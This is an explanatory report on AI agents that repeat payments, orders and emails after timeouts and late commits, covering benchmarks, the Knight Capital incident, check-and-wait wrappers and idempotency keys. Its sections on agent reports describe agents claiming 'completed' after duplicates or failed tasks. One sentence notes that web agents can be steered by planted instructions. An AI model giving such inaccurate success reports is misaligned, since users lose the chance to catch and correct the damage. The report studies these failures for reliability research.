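AppWorld's evaluator passed both runs on all eleven requirements. It checks who received money and whether each payment was $200, so a second $200 payment to Alex passes both checks.

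Lia and Roy Dipta injected the same kind of error into 609 tasks and tested 16 models in about 33,500 runs. Sometimes the action had taken effect before the error and sometimes it hadn't. They flagged a run if the agent repeated an action that had already worked, or never redid one that had failed. They flagged 54% of runs, and a real duplicate occurred in 41.3% of those, or about 22% of all runs with the error. In about half of the flagged runs, the app refused the repeated request, and in a few more the repeat changed nothing.

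Multiplying the two rates for each model gives duplicate rates that vary widely. GPT-6 Astra produced duplicates in about 3% of its runs with the error, Claude Fable 5.1 in about 4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29%, which is about the same as the weakest open-weight models. These rates aren't directly comparable to LIMBO's because they include runs in which the action had failed and a retry was correct.

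The evaluator usually detected a problem in runs with a real duplicate. Only 21% of them still passed, so Alex's case is in the minority. For example, a second order in a shopping task leaves an extra record that a stricter evaluator can detect.

AppWorld agents act by writing short Python programs, which may make it easier to duplicate an action by mistake. A program that pays eight people in a loop will start again with the first person if the agent reruns it unchanged after an error.

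### Failures that nobody injected

All the rates so far come from faults that researchers created on purpose. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) instead looked for failures that arose naturally in 13,988 recorded AppWorld runs. It searched for programs that crashed after at least one request that changes something. For example, if a program adds an item to a cart, saves an address and then fails while placing the order, the cart and the address have already changed. An ordinary bug in the agent's code can cause this, even when no acknowledgement goes missing.

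Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 such crashes, or about one for every seven runs. In 70.6% of them, the agent rewrote its program and issued the earlier requests again. That figure isn't a duplicate rate either, since some of those repeats do no harm. To find out how many did harm, they replayed a random sample of 200 cases and compared the databases before the crash, after it and at the end of the run.

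In 143 cases, the researchers could confirm that the crashed program had changed something and could judge what followed. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of them. Weighting the cases to represent the whole collection gives a harm rate of 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated an effect. The others deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

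The sample provides little evidence about current models. Half of the 200 cases come from models released before 2025, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and only nine involve a model from 2026. The harm rate was lower for the newer half (14.6%, compared with 29.5% for the older half), but one small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounts for 86 of those 100 newer cases. Nearly all the confirmed cases come from one shopping app.

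Agents occasionally repeat an action even when nothing has gone wrong. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service and sales tasks, includes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to take a $15.50 payment, send a receipt, award 155 loyalty points and log the transaction. All four tools succeeded on its first turn, but later in the conversation it ran the checkout again, and the customer ended up with 310 points. The check on the points balance failed, while the checks on the agent's actions, their order and its reply all passed. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such duplicates occur. LIMBO's episodes without a fault produced no duplicates, but agents there received a single instruction and no further messages from a customer.

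### From test rates to everyday use

The 56% duplication rate applies only to requests that commit late, not to all of an agent's actions. In LIMBO, services commit late because Li made them do so. The expected number of duplicates per action is the sum of *p* × *d* over all types of fault, where *p* is how often the fault occurs and *d* is how often the agent then produces a duplicate. These studies measure *d*, but none measures *p* for a real service.

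Rare faults can cause most of the duplicates. Suppose an agent sends a million requests to a service that loses one acknowledgement in 1,000 and commits one request in 10,000 late (both frequencies are invented). At the frontier models' rates from LIMBO, the 1,000 lost acknowledgements lead to 5 duplicates and the 100 late commits lead to 56. A company that wants to predict its own duplicates therefore needs to know how often its services finish a request after the caller has stopped waiting.

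For agents that click on screens, even *d* is unknown, because all the agents in these tests called programming interfaces or wrote code. It is reasonable to infer that late commits are the closest match to a slow "Place order" button, because in both cases the agent checks, correctly sees no order, and acts again before the first order appears. The rate could be lower than in LIMBO if the shop's page disables the button after one click. It could also be higher, because a clicking agent has no field for an idempotency key, and keys kept about a tenth of LIMBO's requests safe.

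## What harm do duplicates do, and does anyone notice them?

A single duplicate often does little harm. The customer can send back a second desk lamp, and a colleague who gets the same email twice may only be puzzled. The extra $200 that Claude Sonnet 5 sent to the coworker Alex was worse. The harm grows with the value of each action and with the number of repeats before someone stops them. A 2012 accident at a stockbroker, which involved ordinary automation rather than an AI agent, shows how many repeats can occur when the program that sends orders receives no confirmation that they have been filled.

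### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software flooded the market with orders that no customer had placed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the causes in its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

The software, called SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to trading venues until it had filled the parent. For a purchase of 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100 shares each. Sending many similar orders was therefore normal, and the software needed a running count of the shares already traded so that it would stop once the parent order was filled.

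Knight stopped using Power Peg, an old feature of SMARS, in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved that count to an earlier point in the SMARS code, so Power Peg lost access to it. Knight didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders without limit if anything had switched it on.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. The new code reused a flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the server the technician had missed.

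That server received 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of child orders for them, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

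The trading venues reported the trades to Knight, and another part of its system recorded that the customer orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS. An AI agent is in a similar position when its harness leaves a completed order out of a summary.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

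They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code, which they suspected, from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. A team that sees only the symptoms of a duplicate can easily remove the wrong part.

The SEC listed safeguards that Knight lacked, including a comparison of the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. LIMBO's grader makes much the same comparison. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

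Knight is an extreme case, not a forecast for AI agents. In LIMBO, an agent's duplicates usually consist of one extra email or post. But Power Peg could do its damage without intelligence because it was fast, had permission to trade, and kept no count of what it had already done.

### What agents report after a duplicate

A person who delegates a task often reads only the agent's final report. In LIMBO, the agent can use that report to tell the user what to check. Li looked at the 1,279 episodes in the main comparison that contained at least one duplicate. In 90% of them (95% interval 78% to 96%), the agent reported the status as "completed". In 80%, it also listed nothing as uncertain.

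Some of these reports were wrong through no fault of the agent, because after a redelivery it has no reason to list anything as uncertain. Li's duplicate rates imply that redelivery caused roughly half of the 1,279 episodes. Even if every one of those ended with an empty list, the agent must also have listed nothing in more than half of the others. Nearly all of the others included a timeout or a server error, so the agent could have warned the user that an earlier request had returned no clear answer and might have gone through.

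Agents also wrongly claim success when no duplicate is involved. Lia and Roy Dipta checked the final messages of 16 models on AppWorld tasks. When the models failed tasks with no planted problem, they still claimed success 81% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 45% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98% for one of the Qwen models. Claude Sonnet 5, which paid Alex twice, was at 94%.

An unclear server error raised the share of all runs with a false claim from 27.4% to 39.8%. The share of failed runs rose by almost the same amount, about 13 percentage points. The errors therefore seem to have increased false claims mainly by causing more failures, and the models already claimed success after most failures.

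A false report matters most when the user could still limit the damage. Users can call the bank if they learn at once that a payment may have gone out twice, but they probably won't if the agent reports "completed". The agents in these tests rarely repaired the damage themselves. Trofimov and Novikov found 51 recoveries in their sample that included a harmful action, whether a duplicate, a deletion or a wrong order. In 49 of them, the damage remained when the run ended.

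### Why a correct result can hide a duplicate

Checking the agent's output may not reveal a duplicate either. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system for running agents in the cloud and on personal devices, and includes a crash test with a job of six stages, each of which leaves a record in an outside database. The test killed the agent's process after the third stage took effect but before the runtime noted that it was complete. All 24 runs eventually produced exactly the right output, but they left 174 records in the database instead of 144.

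In the six runs without saved progress, the replacement process restarted from the first stage, so each run carried out three stages twice. Nothing in the output indicated the repetition. The extra effects showed up only in the outside database, which kept a row for each one.

Trofimov and Novikov describe a similar result from Rubicon, another study of agents that crash between acting and recording the action. Its 30 live runs showed that an agent can report a task as complete without revealing that it duplicated an action. The study also found that the scoring program of τ²-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark, accepts a refund that the agent has issued twice.

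Even a person who looks up the payment may miss the duplicate by checking the wrong system. *FinalityBench* (2026) simulates an order that four systems record separately: a payment processor, an accounting ledger, a company's business-management software and a bank. If the message that a payment has settled arrives twice, the processor overwrites the "settled" status with the same status, so its record looks normal. The business software also keeps one entry per order. The ledger adds a line for every message, so it records the payment twice, and the bank statement also shows a duplicate.

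To find this duplicate, someone has to compare the ledger or the bank statement with the processor's records. An agent that checks only the processor will see one settled payment every time. In this example the message arrives twice, so the repeated entry may be a bookkeeping error rather than a second withdrawal, which is another reason to compare the systems before correcting anything.

Software can also search an agent's actions for repeats. Trofimov and Novikov tested a simple rule that raises an alarm if, right after a crash, the agent calls a function that had already created or added something before the crash. About 91% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 75% of the duplicates. Those it missed included repeats that came later in the run, and it would also miss redelivery.

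### Are agents more careful when an action is irreversible?

One might expect an agent to hesitate longer before repeating an action it can't undo. In LIMBO, emails and comments on support tickets count as irreversible, while a charge is reversible because the agent can refund it. The email tool's description includes an explicit warning that sent messages cannot be recalled.

Li found that after an unclear failure, agents repeated the action without checking in 9.6% of episodes with an irreversible action and 6.3% with a reversible one. The difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.25), and its 90% interval runs from 1.6 percentage points fewer unchecked repeats of irreversible actions to 8.5 points more. If the difference is real, agents were slightly more careless with irreversible actions, which call for more care.

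Li's planned test of whether the two rates were within five points of each other was also inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the rates differ. The agents probably weren't much more cautious with irreversible actions, though, since even the favorable end of the interval is a difference of less than two points.

The result may not carry over to actions with more serious consequences. A second email to a colleague can't be undone but is rarely serious, while a duplicate charge can hurt a customer more even though it can be refunded. An agent might be more careful with a large bank transfer than with either, but LIMBO doesn't test this. The instruction to perform every action exactly once applied to the whole task, so it may have evened out differences that would appear in ordinary use.

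### Incidents with deployed agents

There are few well-documented cases of a deployed agent repeating an action that had already worked. The clearest is the repeated swap of 200 USDT, which the cryptocurrency system's operators described themselves. A lookup that showed the first swap could have prevented the loss.

Several better-known accidents look similar but have other causes. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent was correcting discrepancies in its accounts when it hit a corrupted value, and the tool meant to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the problem and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. It also disrupted live business transactions.

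This was a plain error loop. A limit on attempts or spending would have ended it, but checking whether an earlier attempt had worked would not, since the account describes no successful correction that the agent overlooked. At Knight, by contrast, the orders succeeded, and each one added to the loss.

An unwanted quantity isn't proof of a duplicate either. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, November 2026) describes an investor, Matt Smith, who received 72 eggs he hadn't asked for. His shopping agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart. It first suggested that it had misread his list, but the list had no eggs on it, and the agent could find no note explaining the number. Nothing in the published exchange indicates that it placed an order twice, so a shop that checked for repeated orders would still have delivered the eggs.

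Owners see some duplicates only as a higher bill. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a platform on which agents delegate work to one another. The platform keeps file changes in a separate workspace, so a crashed or retried job doesn't save them twice. But agents can still install software packages or write to a database twice, and the language model's provider charges again for a retried request. The platform keeps no record of what it has already spent on these requests, so these retries are the least visible duplicates.

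The small number of confirmed cases is poor evidence of how common duplicates are. An error loop ends in a large bill or a stopped system, so someone investigates. A duplicate payment leaves two valid payments and, judging by the tests, a report of success. Some owners may not notice it, and many who do probably correct it as a billing mistake without asking whether an agent caused it.

### A fault in the service or a safety problem?

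Engineers who see duplicates as a design fault in the service have a strong case, because a person who clicks "Pay" twice or a retry library can produce them without an agent. Li's redelivery results fit this view especially well, since the choice of model made almost no difference. Li concludes that the most effective remedy tested was a service that makes repeated requests harmless, and asks services to accept idempotency keys, offer a lookup for every action, and state how long a request can remain pending.

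But different agents can get very different results from the same service. On late commits, GPT-6 Astra produced far fewer duplicates than Claude Opus 5.5. Li replies that when a commit is late and the service accepts no key, a model can't finish the job exactly once by itself. At best, it can decline to act, by asking someone or reporting the action as uncertain. That is true, but users who prefer an unfinished task to a second payment still have a reason to choose the more cautious agent.

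Those who call this a safety problem point out that a programmer writes an ordinary retry rule once and colleagues can review and test it, whereas an agent decides each time whether to retry and may rewrite its whole program after an error. Some of the harm that Trofimov and Novikov found, such as orders for the wrong product, involved no duplicate, so a service that blocks repeated requests wouldn't have prevented it.

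The rule that searches for repeats caught 75% of duplicates but only 41% of all the harm. Among the newer models in the sample, where duplicates made up a smaller share of the harm, it caught 15%. One small model supplied most of those newer cases, so the 15% may not hold for others.

Speed is a weaker argument for treating agents as a special case. An agent can act thousands of times before anyone looks, as the accounting case shows, but Knight's router was far faster. False reports are more distinctive of agents, because ordinary software typically passes on an error code or stops, while an agent tells its user in a summary that the work is done. Fixing the service would prevent the duplicate and so make many of these summaries true, but it wouldn't make agents better at saying what they don't know.

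*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and in these terms both sides are partly right. An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way on repeated runs, robust if it copes with faults and rephrased instructions, and predictable if its confidence matches its results. "Safety" here means only that the harm stays limited when the agent fails. It doesn't cover attacks or whether the agent has the right values.

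A double charge after a timeout involves several of these parts. The agent has handled a fault badly, it probably hasn't detected its own mistake, and the customer has lost money. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as 1 − *P* × *S*, where *P* is the probability that the agent breaks a rule and *S* is the average severity of the violations, on a scale up to 1. An agent that charged the wrong amount in 1% of its tasks, with a severity of 0.5, would score 0.995.

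One paper treats safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet, because a rare but severe failure would almost vanish if safety were averaged with the other scores. On the paper's customer-service benchmark, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in all the models, although the newest models broke the rules much less often overall.

Their scores could still miss duplicates. Robustness to faults is the share of tasks that an agent completes with faults divided by the share it completes without them, and most models score close to the maximum. This score doesn't drop when an agent charges a customer twice after a timeout, if the benchmark's grader passes the run. For safety, a language model checks the record of the agent's actions for violations, but redelivery doesn't add a second action to that record.

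An agent's remaining errors matter more when no person reviews its work. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an agent acting alone where the stakes are high needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unreliability stops being an issue. At 99.9%, an agent that handles 10,000 payments still gets ten wrong. If a person approves each payment, a less accurate agent may be good enough.

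Princeton University's submission *RFC AI Agent Security*, which is based on the same research, says that agents cause harm of very different severity even without an attacker. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) steered four web agents with instructions planted in places such as comments and advertisements, so a hostile page could also make an agent repeat an action, for instance by showing a fake notice that a payment had failed.

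Duplicates are a poor example of an AI safety problem in the wider sense, which concerns what systems aim at. The agents in these studies were trying to do what the user had asked, and a duplicate gained them nothing. It would be different if an agent realized it had paid twice and concealed it. Li's figures don't show whether that ever happened, because they record only what the agents reported, not what they had realized by then.

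## Does checking first, or waiting longer, prevent duplicates?

The LIMBO results showed that checking first helps when a lookup can reveal what has already happened, but not while the action is still pending. Checking can also mislead the agent if the lookup returns old data. Waiting before the check solves both problems only if the agent knows how long the delays can last.

### The procedure step by step

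The procedure is called verify-before-retry. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, published in August 2026, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana built it into a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools. The wrapper handles each action as follows:

1. It sends the request and reads the response.
2. If the response clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper passes that on and stops.
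3. If the outcome is ambiguous, it pauses and then looks up the current state.
4. If the lookup shows that the action is done, it reports success without repeating anything.
5. If the lookup shows that the action is not done, it sends the request again.
6. If the lookup is inconclusive, the answer is "unknown", and the wrapper pauses and checks again.
7. If it reaches its limit on attempts, it reports failure.

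The wrapper returns "unknown" when a lookup may be out of date. If it could return only "done" or "not done", a wrong "done" could cause the action to be skipped, and a wrong "not done" could cause it to be duplicated.

The lookup also has to check the right details and find the right record. An invoice row may exist but lack its amount, so the wrapper has to compare the invoice number and amount too. If a customer bought the same desk lamp last year, a search for "desk lamp" returns the old order, and the agent may wrongly conclude that today's order went through. Mansoor and colleagues point out that software can't tell from a request alone what counts as done, so a developer has to write a check for each kind of action.

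### What checking achieved in tests

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana compared the wrapper with an agent told to retry immediately without checking. Both ran on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulated environment. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message. The other was to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. They ran each combination of task, method and fault level 25 times, for a total of 300 runs. At the high fault level, the probability was 35% for a timeout and 25% for a delayed lookup, and there were also partial updates and conflicts with other changes.

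The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate.

| Fault level | Customer task, immediate retry | Customer task, wrapper | Invoice task, immediate retry | Invoice task, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The number of runs with duplicates fell from 18 (72%) to 5 (20%), a drop that is very unlikely to be chance. The paper calls the reduction significant in every setting, but its *p*-values for the customer task are slightly above the usual 5% threshold at the low and medium levels (0.050 and 0.062).

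Checking probably helps less in practice than this comparison suggests. The other agent had instructions not to check, whereas the best current models usually check without a wrapper. The wrapper also attached idempotency keys to its requests, which may explain part of the improvement.

A second experiment separated checking from retrying. It used a different configuration and only the customer task at the medium fault level, so its rates aren't comparable with those in the table. The agent that retried immediately completed about 58% of its tasks and produced duplicates in about 42% of runs. A version that checked but never retried completed about 80%, with duplicates in 20%. The full procedure, which checked and then retried if necessary, completed about 72%, with duplicates in 28%.

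Checking without retrying therefore did no worse than the full procedure. The eight-point differences could easily be chance in an experiment of this size, so they don't show that retrying does harm. The result also depends on the kind of faults simulated. Timeouts in this simulator occur after the service has started or finished the work, so often nothing is left to retry. An agent that never retried would leave much more work undone on a service that loses many requests before they arrive.

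Li tested a similar wrapper in LIMBO, the sandbox described earlier, with four models. If a model tried to repeat a request after an ambiguous error, the wrapper looked up the state first and sent the request only if the effect was missing. This changed exactly-once success by at most one percentage point for three frontier models, which already checked for themselves. The weaker MAI-Code 1.1 Flash improved from 59% to 62%. Five sentences of advice in its prompt, including a reminder that a timeout doesn't mean failure, helped more, raising its score to 67%.

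### Why an empty lookup doesn't rule out a late commit

Suppose an agent orders the desk lamp through a programming interface and the request times out. For simplicity, we count time from the timeout and assume that the lookup shows every order as soon as it is recorded.

| Time | If the order never arrived | If the order is still pending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sees a timeout | The agent sees a timeout |
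| 60 s | The lookup shows no order, so the agent orders again and the shop records a lamp | The lookup shows no order, so the agent orders again and the shop records a lamp |
| 90 s | Nothing happens | The original order takes effect and the shop records a second lamp |

The agent has the same information in both cases when it decides to order again. The lookup is accurate, as it was with Claude Opus 5.5's LinkedIn post, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help.

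Waiting until 100 seconds would prevent this duplicate, since the lookup would then show the original order. But if the original order took 150 seconds, the agent would still order a second lamp. Any fixed wait has the same problem when a request takes longer than the wait.

Li generalizes this in Proposition 1, which covers a non-idempotent action without an idempotency key and an agent that decides what to do only from what it observes. Suppose the agent is certain to complete the task within time *T* if the original request never takes effect. Let *δ* be the delay before a pending request takes effect, and *λ* the visibility lag, the time before a lookup can show the effect. Under the proposition, the agent is certain to produce a duplicate if *δ* > *T* + *λ*.

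The proof compares the two columns of the table. If the original request is lost, the agent can complete the task only by sending it again, so it must do so by time *T*. If the request is instead pending, every lookup returns the same result as if it were lost, until its effect becomes visible. The agent has no reason to behave differently, so it sends the request again by time *T*. The original then also takes effect, so the action happens twice.

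The argument proves slightly more than the proposition. The agent produces a duplicate whenever *δ* + *λ* is greater than *T*, because the effect of the original request becomes visible only at *δ* + *λ*. In the lamp example, *T* is 60 seconds, *λ* is zero and *δ* is 90 seconds, so the condition holds.

An agent can avoid the duplicate by never resending the request, but then it can't guarantee that it will complete the task. The proof also wouldn't apply if the agent could tell the two cases apart, for example by asking a person who can see pending requests. Idempotency keys instead make the second request harmless.

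Checking a service's current state before acting doesn't reliably prevent duplicates, because the check can miss requests that are still pending. Li built a wrapper that could read the exact current state of every service without lag, but couldn't read pending requests. In episodes with a 90-second late commit, it produced duplicates 46% of the time, compared with 61% for the models alone. When Li gave a wrapper access to pending requests too, the rate fell to zero.

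Telling a cautious model that its retries will be checked can make it less cautious. Li's most elaborate realistic wrapper, the guard, checked again after the documented visibility lag, blocked repeats it couldn't check, and told the model it would verify before any identical retry. With the guard, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash's exactly-once success rose from 59% to 76%, but GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate on late commits rose from 50% to 71%. GPT-6 Sol asked the simulated operator in 12% of late-commit episodes without the guard but in only 3% with it, when it more often relied on a check and a retry. According to Li, the promise discouraged the model from asking, even though the guard's check couldn't detect a pending request either.

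### When the lookup runs behind

A check can also miss an action that has already taken effect. Suppose the agent emails a release announcement, the mail service sends it immediately, and the acknowledgement gets lost. The Sent folder can take two minutes to update. If the agent searches the folder after ten seconds, it finds nothing and sends the email again.

Li measured duplicates in 947 episodes in which an acknowledgement was lost and the agent checked before repeating anything. Duplicates occurred in 13.4% of episodes where the check could return out-of-date results and in 0.8% of episodes where the results were always up to date.

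Agents can duplicate more actions when they have a lookup than when they don't. In LIMBO, agents can't look up their posts on X. After faults where the action had taken effect or was about to, frontier models duplicated 13% of these posts, compared with about 30% of the non-idempotent actions they could look up. The models usually trusted a lookup when they had one, but without one they asked the operator in 87% of cases. This result depends on an operator who always knows the answer, and only one of LIMBO's platforms lacks a lookup, so it isn't a reason to remove lookups from real services.

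Delays like these are common in real services. *Search*, a page in the payment company Stripe's developer documentation, warns against searching for a charge immediately after making it. New data normally becomes searchable in under a minute, but an outage can delay it. An outage may also cause timeouts, so search may be least reliable when an agent needs to check whether a charge went through. Stripe instead recommends its list functions, which don't have this delay.

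According to *Read consistency*, published by the billing service Chargebee, fetching a single record returns its current state, but a list may omit a recent change. An agent that has learned to use lists on Stripe would therefore choose the wrong lookup on Chargebee. After a timeout, though, the agent may be unable to fetch the single record because it needs the record's identifier. If the service assigns the identifier, it was in the response that never arrived.

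According to PayPal's *List transactions*, a completed transaction can take up to three hours to appear in the list. The response includes the time of the last data refresh. If that refresh took place before the agent sent its payment, an empty list is no evidence that the payment failed.

Some services don't state a maximum delay. Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual computers, and a command that refers to a newly created one may return a "not found" error. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* explains that the computer may exist despite this error. It advises developers to repeat the lookup, waiting a couple of seconds at first and increasing the wait to a few minutes. An agent that treated the first error as proof that the computer didn't exist could rent a second one.

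### How long is long enough?

Let Δ be the longest time that a request can remain pending after the agent sends it. If the request takes effect at all, it does so by Δ, and a lookup can show the effect by Δ + *λ*. If a lookup after that point is empty, the request failed and won't take effect later, so the agent can safely send it again.

The agent needs to know both the visibility lag and the maximum processing time. If it knows only the lag, it can't tell when the lag begins, because the request may not have taken effect yet. If it knows only the maximum processing time, it can't tell whether the action has completed but doesn't appear in the lookup yet. Li notes that few programming interfaces document how long a request can remain pending, and none of LIMBO's tools do.

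Agents in LIMBO often started counting the lag too early. In the late-commit episodes, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the request produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a delayed lookup and had waited for the documented lag, but they counted it from the error rather than from when the request took effect. If an email takes effect after 90 seconds and takes another 120 seconds to appear in the Sent folder, the agent has to wait 210 seconds. If it searches after 120 seconds, the email has already gone out but isn't visible yet.

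These agents failed every time, but they waited mainly on services with delayed lookups, where the actions were non-idempotent and accepted no idempotency key. Repeating such a request always produces a duplicate if the original also takes effect, so the failures don't show that waiting does harm.

It makes sense for the agent to check several times during the wait, because it can stop waiting as soon as a lookup shows the order. It has to wait the full time only if every lookup comes back empty.

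A better lookup can also make waiting unnecessary. Liu and colleagues consider a retry without a valid key justified only if, in every explanation that fits the evidence, the original request has ended without any effect. An ordinary "not found" doesn't meet this condition. But their simulator also has an authoritative lookup that distinguishes a pending request from one that has failed for good. If the lookup shows that the request has failed for good, the agent can retry without waiting, even if it knows neither delay.

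### What waiting achieved in LIMBO

To test waiting, Li used a wrapper that intercepted repeated requests. The wrapper waited until a chosen time plus the documented visibility lag had passed since the original request, then checked for the effect and let the repeat through only if the effect was missing. The original request always took effect after 90 seconds in one set of episodes, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other. The table shows exactly-once success and the average simulated time per episode for four models.

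| Wait before the check | Fixed delay: success | Fixed delay: time | Varying delay: success | Varying delay: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| 60 seconds | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| 120 seconds | 99% | 3.8 min | Not tested | Not tested |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| 15 minutes | Not tested | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 min |
| 1 hour | Not tested | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |

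With a fixed delay, a 60-second wait was too short and did little to prevent duplicates. A 120-second wait prevented almost all of them and added less than a minute per episode. A five-minute wait took longer with no further benefit.

When the delay varied, waiting even an hour wasn't always enough to prevent a duplicate. The original request had taken effect within the hour in 82% of the simulated cases. In the rest, the agent avoided a duplicate only if it never repeated the request.

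Longer waits bring less and less benefit because Li chose log-uniform delays. The probability that a request takes effect within *d* seconds is ln(*d*/40) / ln(7,200/40), so each doubling of the wait adds about 13 percentage points. Extending the wait from 5 to 10 minutes covers another 13%, while covering the last 13% requires extending it from one hour to two.

These success rates depend on that choice of delays, as Li acknowledges. If a real service finished nearly every request within ten seconds, a short wait would prevent most duplicates. But unless delays have a maximum, some requests could still take effect after the agent stops waiting, however long it waits.

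The 50 minutes per episode probably overstate how long a wrapper with a one-hour limit has to wait. Li's wrapper checked only at the end of the wait, even if the original request had taken effect after two minutes. A wrapper that checked every minute could have stopped as soon as the effect appeared, with the same success rate. But even a wrapper that knew exactly when each pending request would take effect needed 19.5 minutes per episode on average, because it had to wait for the slow ones.

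Whether such a wait is acceptable depends on the task. Someone who wants a desk lamp next week loses nothing if the agent takes an hour to confirm the order. But if the agent is alerting an on-call engineer, sending the alert twice is better than sending it an hour late.

### Checking an order on a screen

Applying these results to agents that click on screens is again an inference, but an order-history page serves the same purpose as a lookup in a programming interface. If the agent can't tell whether its click on "Place order" worked, it can look for the order on that page. This is safer than clicking again because opening the page only reads information.

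Some shops advise customers to check for an order before placing it again. *How do I know if my order has been placed successfully?*, a help page from the supplement seller Fullscript, suggests looking for a confirmation email or a recent entry in the order history, and trying the order again if neither is there. The page doesn't say how long to wait first. A person may take a few minutes to check both places, but an agent could do so within seconds and order again before the first order appears.

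Order histories can lag much further behind than the lookups in LIMBO. Nespresso warns in *How long does it take to view the order* that an order may take up to two hours to appear in a customer's account. Anthropic's computer-use tool allows pauses of at most 300 seconds, so an agent using it would need 24 pauses to cover two hours. IKEA mentions a delay of several days in *My order is not reflected in my purchase history* and tells customers to contact support if an order is still missing from the history after it arrives. An agent that treated an empty purchase history as proof of failure could order the same item again while the first was on its way.

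A confirmation email may show sooner that an order went through. Nespresso sends one to customers who have an email address on their account, so an agent with access to the mailbox should check it as well as the order history. An email for the right order shows that the order exists, but a missing email is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the email could be late or in the spam folder.

A few shops publish a limit on processing time. Foot Locker tells customers that it may receive an order without processing it immediately. In that case, the customer sees an order number and a message on the screen, and Foot Locker enters the order within 24 hours and only then sends the confirmation email. It asks customers not to press "submit" again or place a new order in the meantime. An agent that overlooks the on-screen message and checks only the mailbox would find no confirmation, perhaps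 for a whole day, although the shop already has the order.

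## How do idempotency keys work, and what do they ask of an agent?

An idempotency key lets an agent safely repeat a request when it doesn't know whether the first attempt went through. The service recognizes the repeat by its key, just as the receiving office in the paper example recognized a resubmitted form by its serial number. The agent doesn't have to check or wait to avoid a duplicate, but it has to use the same key for every attempt at the same action. Ordinary programs do this almost automatically, but agents sometimes leave the key out, change it, or reword the request that goes with it.

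### What the service does with a key

Suppose the agent orders the desk lamp from a shop whose programming interface works like Stripe's. The agent's software makes up a random identifier and sends it with the order in a field called "Idempotency-Key". Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* describe what the service then does:

1. It checks the request. If the parameters are invalid or the client has sent too many requests, it returns an error and saves nothing, so the client can fix the problem and try again.
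2. If the key is new, it starts to carry out the request and saves the response under the key.
3. If a request with the same key and the same parameters arrives later, it returns the saved response without carrying out the order again. A header marks this response as a replay.
4. If the repeat arrives while the first request is still running, it returns a conflict error (HTTP 409). The client should wait and resend with the same key, because a new key could start a second order.
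5. If the repeat has the same key but different parameters, such as two lamps instead of one, it returns an error.

The saved response can be an error. If something breaks partway through a charge and Stripe returns a 500, every repeat with that key gets the same 500, even if the charge went through. Repeating the request can't cause a duplicate, but it also can't tell the agent whether the charge went through. Stripe tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown and look up the charge before they start again with a new key.

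These rules apply to version 1 of Stripe's interface, which covers most of its services. When a client repeats a failed request in version 2, the service instead tries the failed part again and returns an updated response, according to Stripe's *API v2 overview*. Version 2 also generates a key if the client sends none, but this can't protect an agent that repeats a call without a key, because nothing connects the two requests.

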